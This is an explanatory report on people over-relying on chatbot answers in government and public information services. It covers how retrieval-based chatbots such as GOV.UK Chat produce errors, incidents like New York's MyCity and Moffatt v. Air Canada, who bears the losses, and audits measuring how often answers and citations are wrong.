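# Over-reliance on chatbot answers in public information services, and whether users check sources

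## How information chatbots answer, and what over-reliance means

A public information service is any service, run by a government or a company, that people use to learn which rules, entitlements or official advice apply to them. For most of the internet's history, these services gave people pages to read and left them to work out the answer. Chatbots instead give the answer itself, in a few paragraphs of plain language. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to generate more of it. Over-reliance means accepting or acting on a chatbot's answer when it is wrong or leaves out something that matters. People who do this may pay the wrong tax or miss a benefit, and may not find out for months.

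GOV.UK Chat is an official chatbot that draws only on guidance from GOV.UK, the British government's website. The Government Digital Service, the unit that develops it, released it quietly in the GOV.UK app in March 2026 and launched it formally in May. The unit's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) presents it as an alternative to searching 80,000 pages of guidance. Canada's AI Answers is a similar official service. ChatGPT, from the company OpenAI, is a general chatbot that takes questions about visas, recipes or computer code and answers from what the model learned in training, from a web search, or from both. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results, so people often read one without having decided to ask a chatbot.

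The consumer products have far more users than the official ones. GOV.UK Chat had served about 7,800 people and handled about 15,000 questions by its formal launch, while OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. The number of distinct people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 OpenAI study, which says the company counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so one person with two devices could count twice. Google's Gemini chatbot app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Google's chief executive reported that in May 2026 AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, had over 1 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*).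 None of the consumer figures shows how many people ask about tax, benefits or voting.

### From a question to an answer

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant pages and a language model writes an answer from them. A screenshot in the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) shows a user asking whether a small business needs to charge VAT, a sales tax, to people in Italy when it sells a service online. The right answer depends on whether the customers are businesses or private individuals, and on whether the service is automatic, like a download, or performed by a person over a video call. The user's question includes neither fact.

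The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how software prepares the site's content before anyone asks a question. The software filters the content to favour current and authoritative pages, removes pages that contain personal information, and splits the rest into passages that keep their headings. Later steps cannot correct an out-of-date page or supply guidance that GOV.UK lacks. Splitting a page can also separate a rule from its exception. The 2023 prototype used whole pages instead, and it failed on some questions because the page was too long for the model to process.

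A language model classifies the VAT question as a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that GOV.UK content can answer, and chooses a response to match. A separate filter blocks inappropriate questions. An error at this stage causes a needless refusal or an answer to a question the person did not ask. The VAT question should pass, but it will still be ambiguous unless the system asks the user to clarify.

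Next, the system converts the question into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and retrieves passages whose embeddings are close to it. Close embeddings indicate similar meaning, so a passage can match a question even when the two share few words. The system then reorders the matches by document type, using weights that the developers set with specialists in government content. The model receives only the passages that this search finds. However, similarity of meaning is a poor guide to which rule applies. Guidance on selling goods to the EU closely resembles guidance on selling services there, and the rules for business customers use much the same words as the rules for private ones. The Government Digital Service also acknowledges that its search still fails on some unusual phrasings.

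The language model now receives the chosen passages, descriptions of the pages they came from, and an instruction to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance. Two failures can occur at this step. One is hallucination, in which a language model presents false content as fact, such as a VAT threshold that appears in none of the passages. The instruction makes hallucination less common but doesn't eliminate it. Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist on the 2023 experiment, wrote that prompting made the system rely "mainly" on the retrieved text rather than on what the model had learned in training.

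An omission is a missing condition or exception that makes an otherwise accurate answer misleading. Suppose the model correctly writes that a British firm does not charge UK VAT on downloads it sells to private customers in Italy, but leaves out that the firm owes Italian VAT on those sales. An owner who reads no further ends up with a tax debt.

Finally, the system attaches links to the pages it used, and a second filter checks the response before the user sees it. A citation, meaning a link or reference that a chatbot shows as support for its answer, can fail in two ways. The address may not exist, which the Government Digital Service designed its system to avoid, or the page may be real and official but not contain the claim in the answer. Citation support refers to whether the cited page contains what the answer tells the user, which a working link to GOV.UK does not establish.

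So restricting a chatbot to official pages removes only one source of error, unreliable material. The Government Digital Service assesses "groundedness", whether a response sticks to the retrieved content, separately from factual accuracy and completeness. The VAT answer above would do well on groundedness and accuracy but fail on completeness. In the 2023 experiment, experts judged that answers overall fell short of the accuracy GOV.UK requires, and they found a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. That version ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and the developers have since rebuilt the system around Anthropic's models. The experiment is still good evidence of how such errors arise, but not of how common they are now.

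General chatbots and search summaries follow similar steps when they search the web, but they draw on a much wider range of pages. This leads to errors that GOV.UK Chat mostly avoids, such as giving a rule from another country or relying on an old forum post. When a general chatbot answers from training alone, it has no retrieved page to cite, so users who want to check the answer have to find a source themselves.

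### What counts as over-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, which requires a person to tell them apart. For public information, "incorrect" also has to cover omissions, because the Italian VAT answer contains no false sentence.

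Suppose a person puts 100 questions to a chatbot that answers 90 correctly. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Answer is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 5 out of 90, or about 6%. The user handled 87 of the 100 answers appropriately, accepting 85 right ones and rejecting 2 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer would have handled 90 appropriately, with over-reliance of 100%. The two rates need to be reported separately because, when wrong answers are rare, a single overall score hides how the user handles them.

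This user's scepticism led them to reject 2 wrong answers, but also 5 right ones. That is better than accepting every answer only if acting on a wrong answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Rejecting a right answer can lead someone to spend an hour on the telephone or never claim a benefit.

The over-reliance rate is also different from the number of people harmed. If the chatbot improved to 98 right answers in 100 and the user's habits stayed the same, over-reliance would still be 80%, but the expected number of wrong answers accepted would fall from 8 to 1.6. Better accuracy protects people even if they check nothing, though it does not make them better at spotting the remaining errors.

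Researchers do not all measure reliance this way, and the differences affect what their results mean. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, found that definitions of appropriate reliance varied across the literature. Many experiments ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's advice, and then let them revise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures from such studies. "Switch fraction" is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. "Weight of advice" is how far they move towards the AI's answer. For example, someone who guesses that an allowance is £100, reads £200 from the chatbot and settles on £175 has moved three quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75. These measures show how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should have. To show that, an experiment has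 to include both right and wrong advice and report the results for each.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and changes their mind. Someone who starts out wrong and accepts different wrong advice does not count. This definition isolates the damage done by the advice itself, which is useful in a laboratory. It fits public information less well, since people often ask about a visa rule because they don't already have an answer. The table therefore uses the broader definition, and rates from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

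### Confidence, satisfaction and checking

Trust calibration is how closely a user's confidence in a system matches how often the system is right. If the person in the table believes that the chatbot is right nine times in ten, their calibration is perfect. But that belief doesn't help them pick out the ten wrong answers, which are written as fluently as the rest. Good calibration can help a person decide when checking is worth the effort, but to decide whether to reject a particular answer, they need information about that answer.

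Verification means comparing an answer with its cited source, or with an independent one, before acting on it. Opening a link is not enough if the person only glances at the page and sees a familiar logo. Reading the cited page will expose an invented VAT threshold, but if the answer omits an exception that appears on a different page, the cited page will seem to confirm it. Finding that kind of omission takes an independent search, or someone who already knows the rules.

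Trust, satisfaction and reliance are easy to confuse because surveys about chatbots often ask about all three. Trust is a belief about the system, satisfaction is a judgement of the experience, and reliance is what a person does with the answer. A person can have one without the others. A tenant who doubts a chatbot may still follow its advice at midnight because the advice line is closed. Another may ring the council out of habit, despite trusting the chatbot completely.

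Satisfaction is the weakest guide to accuracy, because people who get a wrong answer usually don't know it yet. In the survey that followed the 2023 GOV.UK Chat pilot, which had 157 responses, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The Government Digital Service reported these figures alongside experts' finding that accuracy was too low. The survey shows that people liked the service but contains no information about whether they accepted the wrong answers.

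### When a question is high-stakes

A wrong answer matters more when the possible loss is larger. A wrong opening time for a library may waste a walk, but a wrong income limit for a benefit can cost someone months of payments. Whether the person can undo the mistake matters just as much. Tax authorities often refund an overpayment, but an applicant who leaves a country on bad advice may permanently lose their visa status. Deadlines make otherwise reversible mistakes permanent. In Britain, a person who misses the deadline to register cannot vote in that election, however quickly they discover the error. A close deadline also leaves less time to check an answer.

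It is harder to see from the outside when an answer depends on personal circumstances. Each answer in the table is marked right or wrong, but the same sentence about VAT can be right for a firm that sells to Italian companies and wrong for one that sells to Italian households. An accuracy test that uses a typical case will miss this. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat does not attempt to give advice, which in principle keeps it to general rules. But someone who asks "do I need to charge VAT?" is asking about their own business and will apply a general answer to it. Since the release in March, demand has been strongest for answers on tax, driving and transport, and benefits, where eligibility often depends on such details.

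How much checking makes sense also depends on the stakes. If one answer in ten is wrong and a check always finds the error, checking every answer is worthwhile when the harm from a wrong answer outweighs the effort of ten checks. By that measure, five minutes of reading is easily worthwhile for a question about a visa, but not for one about library hours.

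## Reported incidents, and who bears the loss

### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City added the MyCity chatbot to its website for people who run small businesses. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and, like GOV.UK Chat, relied on official guidance, in this case more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The city told visitors that it was "trained to provide you official NYC Business information" and warned in a smaller note that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content".

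Five months later, reporters tested the chatbot with questions a business owner might ask and published the results in The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The chatbot answered that a restaurant could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it. It also answered that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. In New York, refusing them is illegal discrimination, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. When Rosalind Black, a housing director at the nonprofit Legal Services NYC, ran her own test, the chatbot answered that landlords could charge tenants any rent they liked.

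Asking the chatbot again was a weak check on its answers. One reporter and Quartz each got the right answer about vouchers, but when ten members of The Markup's staff asked separately, all ten got the wrong one.

The answer about tips was wrong in a different way, because it drew a false conclusion from a real rule. When reporters asked whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, the chatbot said yes and cited the city's payroll and tip reporting information. Wilkins quotes its reasoning in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC’s Disastrous AI Chatbot*. The chatbot correctly stated that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, who must report them in turn. From this it concluded that the employer may keep a portion. But a duty to report tips has no bearing on who owns them, and New York's labour rules forbid employers to take any part of them. An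 owner who followed the citation would have found the $20 rule as stated, and could easily have taken that as confirmation of the whole answer.

The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" but argued that developers fix new technology by letting the public find its faults (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). One of the chatbot's answers to Offenhartz that same week was that an employer may fire a worker who complains of sexual harassment. The city rewrote its notice to instruct people to "always double-check" answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked whether they could use the chatbot for professional business advice, it answered yes (The Markup, 2024, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*). Many of its answers came without links, so users often had nothing to check them against.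 Some answers improved within days, but a retest in Entrepreneur's *New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* still produced a minimum wage of $15 an hour instead of the correct $16.

In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to questions about government services in general. At the end of that year the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), which dates the launch to September 2023, found that the chatbot still gave different responses to identical questions. The city's technology office replied that accuracy was above 95% and that only about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors recalculated accuracy for August 2025 using the number of questions people had asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. They rejected the feedback figure because it counted users who gave no feedback as satisfied. Users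 asked more than 2,200 questions that July and August, but only 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. These ratings can't be used to calculate an error rate, because so few people left them and annoyed people are more likely to do so.

In January 2026, while listing ways to close a budget gap, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would remove the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. That was nearly two years after the first reports of its errors.

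The Markup wrote in 2024 that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on a wrong answer, and neither its later reporting nor the audit identifies anyone who did. A business owner did complain to the head of a restaurant association, but that owner had noticed the errors. An employer who followed the advice on tips would have had no reason to complain, and the waiters might not have known why their pay had fallen. MyCity is good evidence that an official chatbot can give illegal advice for years, but not that people relied on it too much.

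### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best record of a person acting on a chatbot's answer and losing money is a small-claims decision from British Columbia, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the answer, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the discount within 90 days of the date on the ticket.

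In that answer, the words "bereavement fares" linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which gave the opposite rule, that the discount did not apply after travel. The law firm Lerners notes that Moffatt did not read the page. Moffatt telephoned the airline and learned that the discounted fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that anyone on the call mentioned late applications. Moffatt then flew at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November, within the 90 days. Air Canada refused, but in February 2023 one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and pointed out the link.

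Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the other side owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement. The claimant must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Air Canada first argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

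The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site and, in effect, that relying on an unchecked answer is unreasonable. Rivers rejected this because Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A customer has no way of knowing which part is accurate. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

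The decision has had more attention than its legal weight justifies. The tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case badly. It mentioned contract terms that might have protected it but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether such terms would work. Low, a legal academic, wondered at the time whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer. Another academic, Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. It is also unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. Air Canada gave no information about how it worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, therefore treats the ruling as a small step from older law on pre-programmed tools.

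Lawyers still start from Moffatt, though. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for their chatbots' fabrications. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) uses Moffatt to frame the same question for South African companies. Two later rulings on general-purpose chatbots, discussed below, went against the person who complained, in large part because of disclaimers.

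### A case of bromide poisoning

Physical harm is harder to trace to a chatbot's answer because patients rarely keep a screenshot. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt in his food with sodium bromide bought online for three months. He then arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations, and doctors treated him for bromide poisoning during a three-week stay.

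The doctors never saw the man's conversation with the chatbot. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It mentioned that context matters, but included no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so if the man received a similar answer, its fault was an omission. That he received one is a guess. The case report establishes what he ate and how it affected him, but not how much of the mistake was his own.

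### Invented cases in court filings

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers should be among the least likely people to act on an unchecked answer, because they know how to look up a case, their profession requires them to do it, and an opponent will catch them if they don't. One of the two did try to check whether a case was real, but he did it by asking ChatGPT, which told him it was.

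Better models have not ended the problem. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy over something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written reasons relied three times on a case that does not exist, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to prosecute six days later. The boy's lawyers found the error in October, once they had the written reasons.

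The judgment does not explain where the citation came from, but the Guardian understands that it came from an AI response during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have meant to use a chatbot. The service's rules already required a person to check AI output, as the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес notes in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026). The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. The service had admitted to a similar incident in an extradition appeal earlier in the year, according to Rose (2026) in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*.

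The main count of court cases involving AI-invented material is *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin), a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but they also include a Quebec arbitrator whose award a court annulled because it relied on nonexistent authorities, and a Georgia prosecutor whom the state's supreme court barred from appearing before it for six months. Some of the lawyers in the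 database had used specialist legal research products, not general chatbots.

The total has tripled in under ten months, but more people are using chatbots, judges now know what to look for, and volunteers send Charlotin cases. The increase therefore doesn't show that chatbots, or the people who use them, have become three times less reliable. Nobody counts the filings in which someone used a chatbot and then removed the errors, so the total can't be converted into an error rate. It also omits errors that no one notices and rulings that lower courts never publish.

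A smaller British collection, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, has the same limits. Lee classes 64% of his 100 entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. He warns that these figures cannot be used to tell which group makes more errors, and that some entries may not involve AI.

Some reported incidents are not cases of over-reliance. The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026) describes a man who represented himself after a divorce and cited four nonexistent decisions from ChatGPT. He filed them even though a lawyer had already told him they did not exist, so the problem was not a failure to check.

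Even without those cases, the record supports the conclusion that training, a professional duty and the threat of a fine do not reliably get people to open the source. A one-line notice on a benefits chatbot seems unlikely to do better with ordinary users, though experiments would need to test that.

### Who pays

The customer won in Moffatt because Air Canada had published both the wrong answer and the right one, and because selling someone a ticket creates a duty to take care over what they are told about it. People who rely on a wrong answer from a government have a weaker claim. Shortly before the MyCity story broke, New York's commissioner for small business services, Kevin Kim, mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel discussion and added, "That can't happen to government." He seems to have meant that the city must not let it happen, but the remark also has some truth as a description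 of the law.

Charles Richmond, a former welder for the US Navy, received a disability pension and asked the Navy's personnel staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an out-of-date rule, so he took on extra work and lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to restore the money because only Congress can authorise payments from public funds. Wrong advice from a chatbot would probably carry no more weight than wrong advice from staff.

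English law is slightly more favourable to taxpayers who rely on official advice. Under the test in *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1990), a court may hold a tax authority to its statement if the taxpayer disclosed all the relevant facts and the statement was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". A taxpayer who relied on a chatbot's general answer with a warning underneath would struggle to meet either condition, because the chatbot was not given all the facts and the warning is itself a qualification.

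The Canada Revenue Agency attaches a notice to its chatbot that people use it at their own risk. The notice changes little about the tax itself, since what a person owes depends on the statute and not on what the agency told them. However, the agency has discretion to cancel penalties and interest, and its published guidance lists incorrect information from the agency as a ground for doing so. The notice could matter here, because an official could reply that the taxpayer had fair warning. A person who underpays by $2,000 on a chatbot's advice would therefore still owe the $2,000, and would have to ask for relief from any penalties and interest.

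Users are in the weakest position when they rely on general chatbots, which have no special connection to the rule in question and carry warnings about errors in their terms and on screen. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court dismissed a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because it thought the warnings meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist who received the output had not believed it.

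In a Chinese case closer to public information, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false details of a campus. The chatbot also promised to pay compensation if it was wrong. In a ruling that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company. It also found that the company was not at fault, partly because it had displayed warnings, and that the user had not proved a loss.

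When someone repeats a chatbot's false answer to a court, they bear some of the loss and other people bear the rest. An Ontario lawyer has to pay $31,150 (Wilson, 2026, *Ontario lawyer ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law*). An Iowa appeals court treated a self-represented woman's arguments as abandoned because she had no valid authority for them, which may have hurt her more than a fine would have. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a complaint by New York judge Linda Kevins that such blunders also waste the opposing side's time and money.

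In 2024, British Columbia's tribunal excused Moffatt from checking the answer given by Air Canada's chatbot. In April 2026, according to Charlotin's database, the same tribunal ignored an argument from a self-represented person who had cited an invented case. The two outcomes are consistent because Moffatt was repeating the company's own words to it, while the second person was vouching to the tribunal for something that neither it nor the opponent had written.

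How far a disclaimer can shift the loss depends on who is reading it. English courts dealt with a similar problem in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990). A surveyor had valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, who relied on the report and did not pay for her own survey. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable and the surveyor was liable. The judges considered factors including whether the buyer could realistically have obtained other advice, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and which side could more easily bear the loss or insure against it. By those tests, a disclaimer on a tax chatbot seems fair when the user is an accountant, but much less fair when the user relies on the chatbot because they cannot afford an accountant.

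### Whether users should have to check

Air Canada's argument failed, but it has some merit. The correct page was one click away, and checking it would have been far easier than a lawsuit. Users also know things that operators do not, such as their own circumstances and how much money depends on the answer. And if operators had to pay for every mistake, they would answer fewer questions to protect themselves. MyCity may be an example. After the bad publicity, the city appeared to limit what the chatbot would answer, and by 2025 the chatbot was turning away ordinary questions about business licences and cash assistance. The loss then falls on people who would have received a correct answer.

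One objection to relying on users to check a chatbot's answers is that people use it to avoid the reading. Andrew Rigie, who represents New York's restaurants, said that if he has to go back to his lawyers to learn whether an answer is correct, "it defeats the purpose" (Allen, 2024, *New York City defends AI chatbot*). An operator can also correct an error once for everybody, whereas each user has to suspect that something is wrong before discovering it.

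A duty to check a chatbot's answer helps only if checking reveals the error, a limit Rivers did not need to consider. Checking would have worked for Moffatt, because the linked page contradicted the answer. It might well have failed for an employer who looked up the tip rule, because the page confirmed the part of the answer that was true. The duty also does nothing for people who never see the answer. If a landlord turns away a tenant with a voucher on a chatbot's advice, the tenant loses the flat without having had a chance to check the advice.

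These arguments favour different sides because they concern different errors. When a chatbot misstates a rule that its operator has published, the operator already has the correct text and can check the answer against it far more easily than users can. In that case, Rivers's reasoning applies to governments as well as airlines, even where the law makes a government hard to sue. When the answer depends on something only the user knows, it is fair to leave that part to the user only if the answer identifies the missing fact. A business owner who gets a confident general rule about VAT, without being told that VAT depends on whether the customers are businesses, doesn't know there is anything to check.

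## Tests of how often answers and their citations are wrong

Unlike incident reports, an audit can measure a chatbot's error rate, because researchers ask it a fixed set of questions and score every answer against the official rules. Auditors published error rates ranging from zero to 90% in 2026, and much of that spread comes from how they chose the questions and what they counted as an error.

### British government guidance

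In February 2026 the Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, published *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how accurately language models answer questions about guidance on GOV.UK. The researchers copied 2,781 pages from the site and had a language model use them to write 22,066 pairs of questions and expected answers, in the voices of invented people who differed in age, income, education and region. They then tested 11 models, seven on 7,355 questions and four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. The models answered without searching the web, so the audit measured what they had learned in training.

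The score, called F1@K, is not an error rate. One language model splits each answer into single claims and checks each claim against the expected answer. Precision is the share of the claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, with a ceiling of 1. The score combines them:

score = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

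If the expected answer contains 10 facts and the model makes 12 claims, 9 of which are supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is about 0.82. The three unsupported claims may be false, or they may be true but missing from the expected answer.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, to 0.87 for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. Scores for individual answers varied widely. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored about 0.96 or better, but its average was 0.81, so the other half must have averaged about 0.64. A user who has had several good answers from such a model has no warning that the next one will be bad.

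Some of the errors were serious. One model's answer was that a person raising a child whose parents have died can claim Guardian's Allowance only if the child has died. Another model gave a pregnant woman the incorrect answer that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. When a small charity asked about its tax deadline, the model gave the standard Self Assessment date without checking the charity's legal form, which determines which return it must file and when.

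The models almost never declined to answer. Majithia and colleagues used a separate program to detect refusals and claims of ignorance, and it flagged between 0% and 1.4% of answers. The program mistook about 1 in 150 valid answers for a refusal, so only Kimi K2 clearly declined more often than the program's mistakes would explain.

The researchers also showed each model three sample answers in the style they wanted. Six models then wrote shorter answers, and five of them scored lower. The Open Data Institute presents this as evidence that models lose accuracy when people push them to be concise. But the losses were small, at about 0.01 for three of the five models and less than 0.05 for the other two. The researchers also gave the models examples to copy rather than telling them to be brief, so the shorter length may not have caused the lower scores.

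Small differences should also be read cautiously because Claude 4.5 Haiku made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the expected answers contained. If an expected answer has 10 facts and the model makes 27 claims, a score of 0.87 requires the judge to count at least 21 of those claims as supported by the 10 facts. That can happen if the model repeats itself or if the judge is too lenient. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11 tested. Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of its verdicts with human ones and found only minor differences.

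GOV.UK Chat searches the official pages before it answers, which should prevent many of these mistakes. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes free tax guides, tested it with common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports a mixture of good and bad answers. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, the chatbot correctly answered that the threshold for savings income is £10,000, and added that other factors might still require a return.

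The chatbot gave a worse answer when asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. It said that none would be due, but tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. An owner who bought a rental house for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000 may owe tax on a gain of £100,000, despite having received nothing.

One chatbot answer was partly right. The testers asked, "My pension is £33,000, do I need to give you back my heating ..." They meant the winter fuel payment, which pensioners have to repay if their total taxable income is over £35,000. The chatbot's reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment."

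If this pensioner also had £3,000 a year of taxable income from rent, the total would be £36,000, £1,000 over the threshold, and the correct answer would be yes. The "No" is right only if the pensioner's other taxable income is £2,000 or less. The question didn't mention other income, and the chatbot answered as though there were none.

Further down, the chatbot did advise checking whether the user's income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance. A reader who gets that far has a fair chance of noticing the problem. But someone who thinks of their pension as their income will compare £33,000 with £35,000 and feel reassured. An auditor could reasonably mark this answer as right, incomplete or wrong, depending on how much of it they expect a person to read.

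LITRG does not say how many questions it asked or give an error rate. It reports that accuracy on tax seemed lower than the 90% the government had measured across all topics, but acknowledges that its sample was much smaller. The test is good evidence that particular failures happen in the live service, though it gives only a weak indication of how often they happen.

### American elections

Voting rules are a hard test for a chatbot because they differ between states and change between elections. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked each model 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 responses. Fifteen were ordinary questions on topics such as registration, identification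 and voting by mail, and the other five each contained a false or misleading claim about elections. This time the models could search the web.

For the ordinary questions, the researchers first wrote full answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible problems in each response, and seven analysts then classified the responses by hand. In English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones but more often left out a condition or a deadline.

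De la Fuente and colleagues single out the outdated and inaccurate English answers, 12% of the total, as those that could mislead people and affect their ability to vote. That figure seems too low, because their own scoring rule counts an answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away. The relevant figure for voters is the 29% of answers that were outdated, inaccurate or incomplete.

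Five of the six models gave an outdated answer about Arizona, where election officials contact voters whose signature on a postal ballot doesn't match their records. The models answered that these voters had five business days after the election to fix the problem, but for 2026 the law gives them five calendar days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday 8 November. Under the models' answer it would have been Tuesday 10 November, and a voter who relied on that and waited until Monday would have lost their vote.

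OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 84%. The other four models, from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, did so for between 61% and 66%. Overall, the models handled falsehoods better than they explained procedure. They rejected the false or misleading claims in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, probably because journalists had already debunked many of those claims at length.

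These rates probably overstate the problem nationally, since the researchers picked several states because they had recent rule changes and litigation. They also accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards found in the companies' public apps.

Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. The Washington Post published the test in October 2026 as *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. Every guide should have named a congressional district, because every voter had a House of Representatives race on their ballot, but 48% of the guides named none. Of the guides that did name a district, 22% named the wrong one.

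These two percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Out of 100 guides, 48 named no district, about 11 named the wrong one and about 41 named the right one. The error rate was therefore about 11% if only wrong districts count as errors, and about 59% if missing districts count too. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported "a nearly 48-percent error rate", which matches neither figure.

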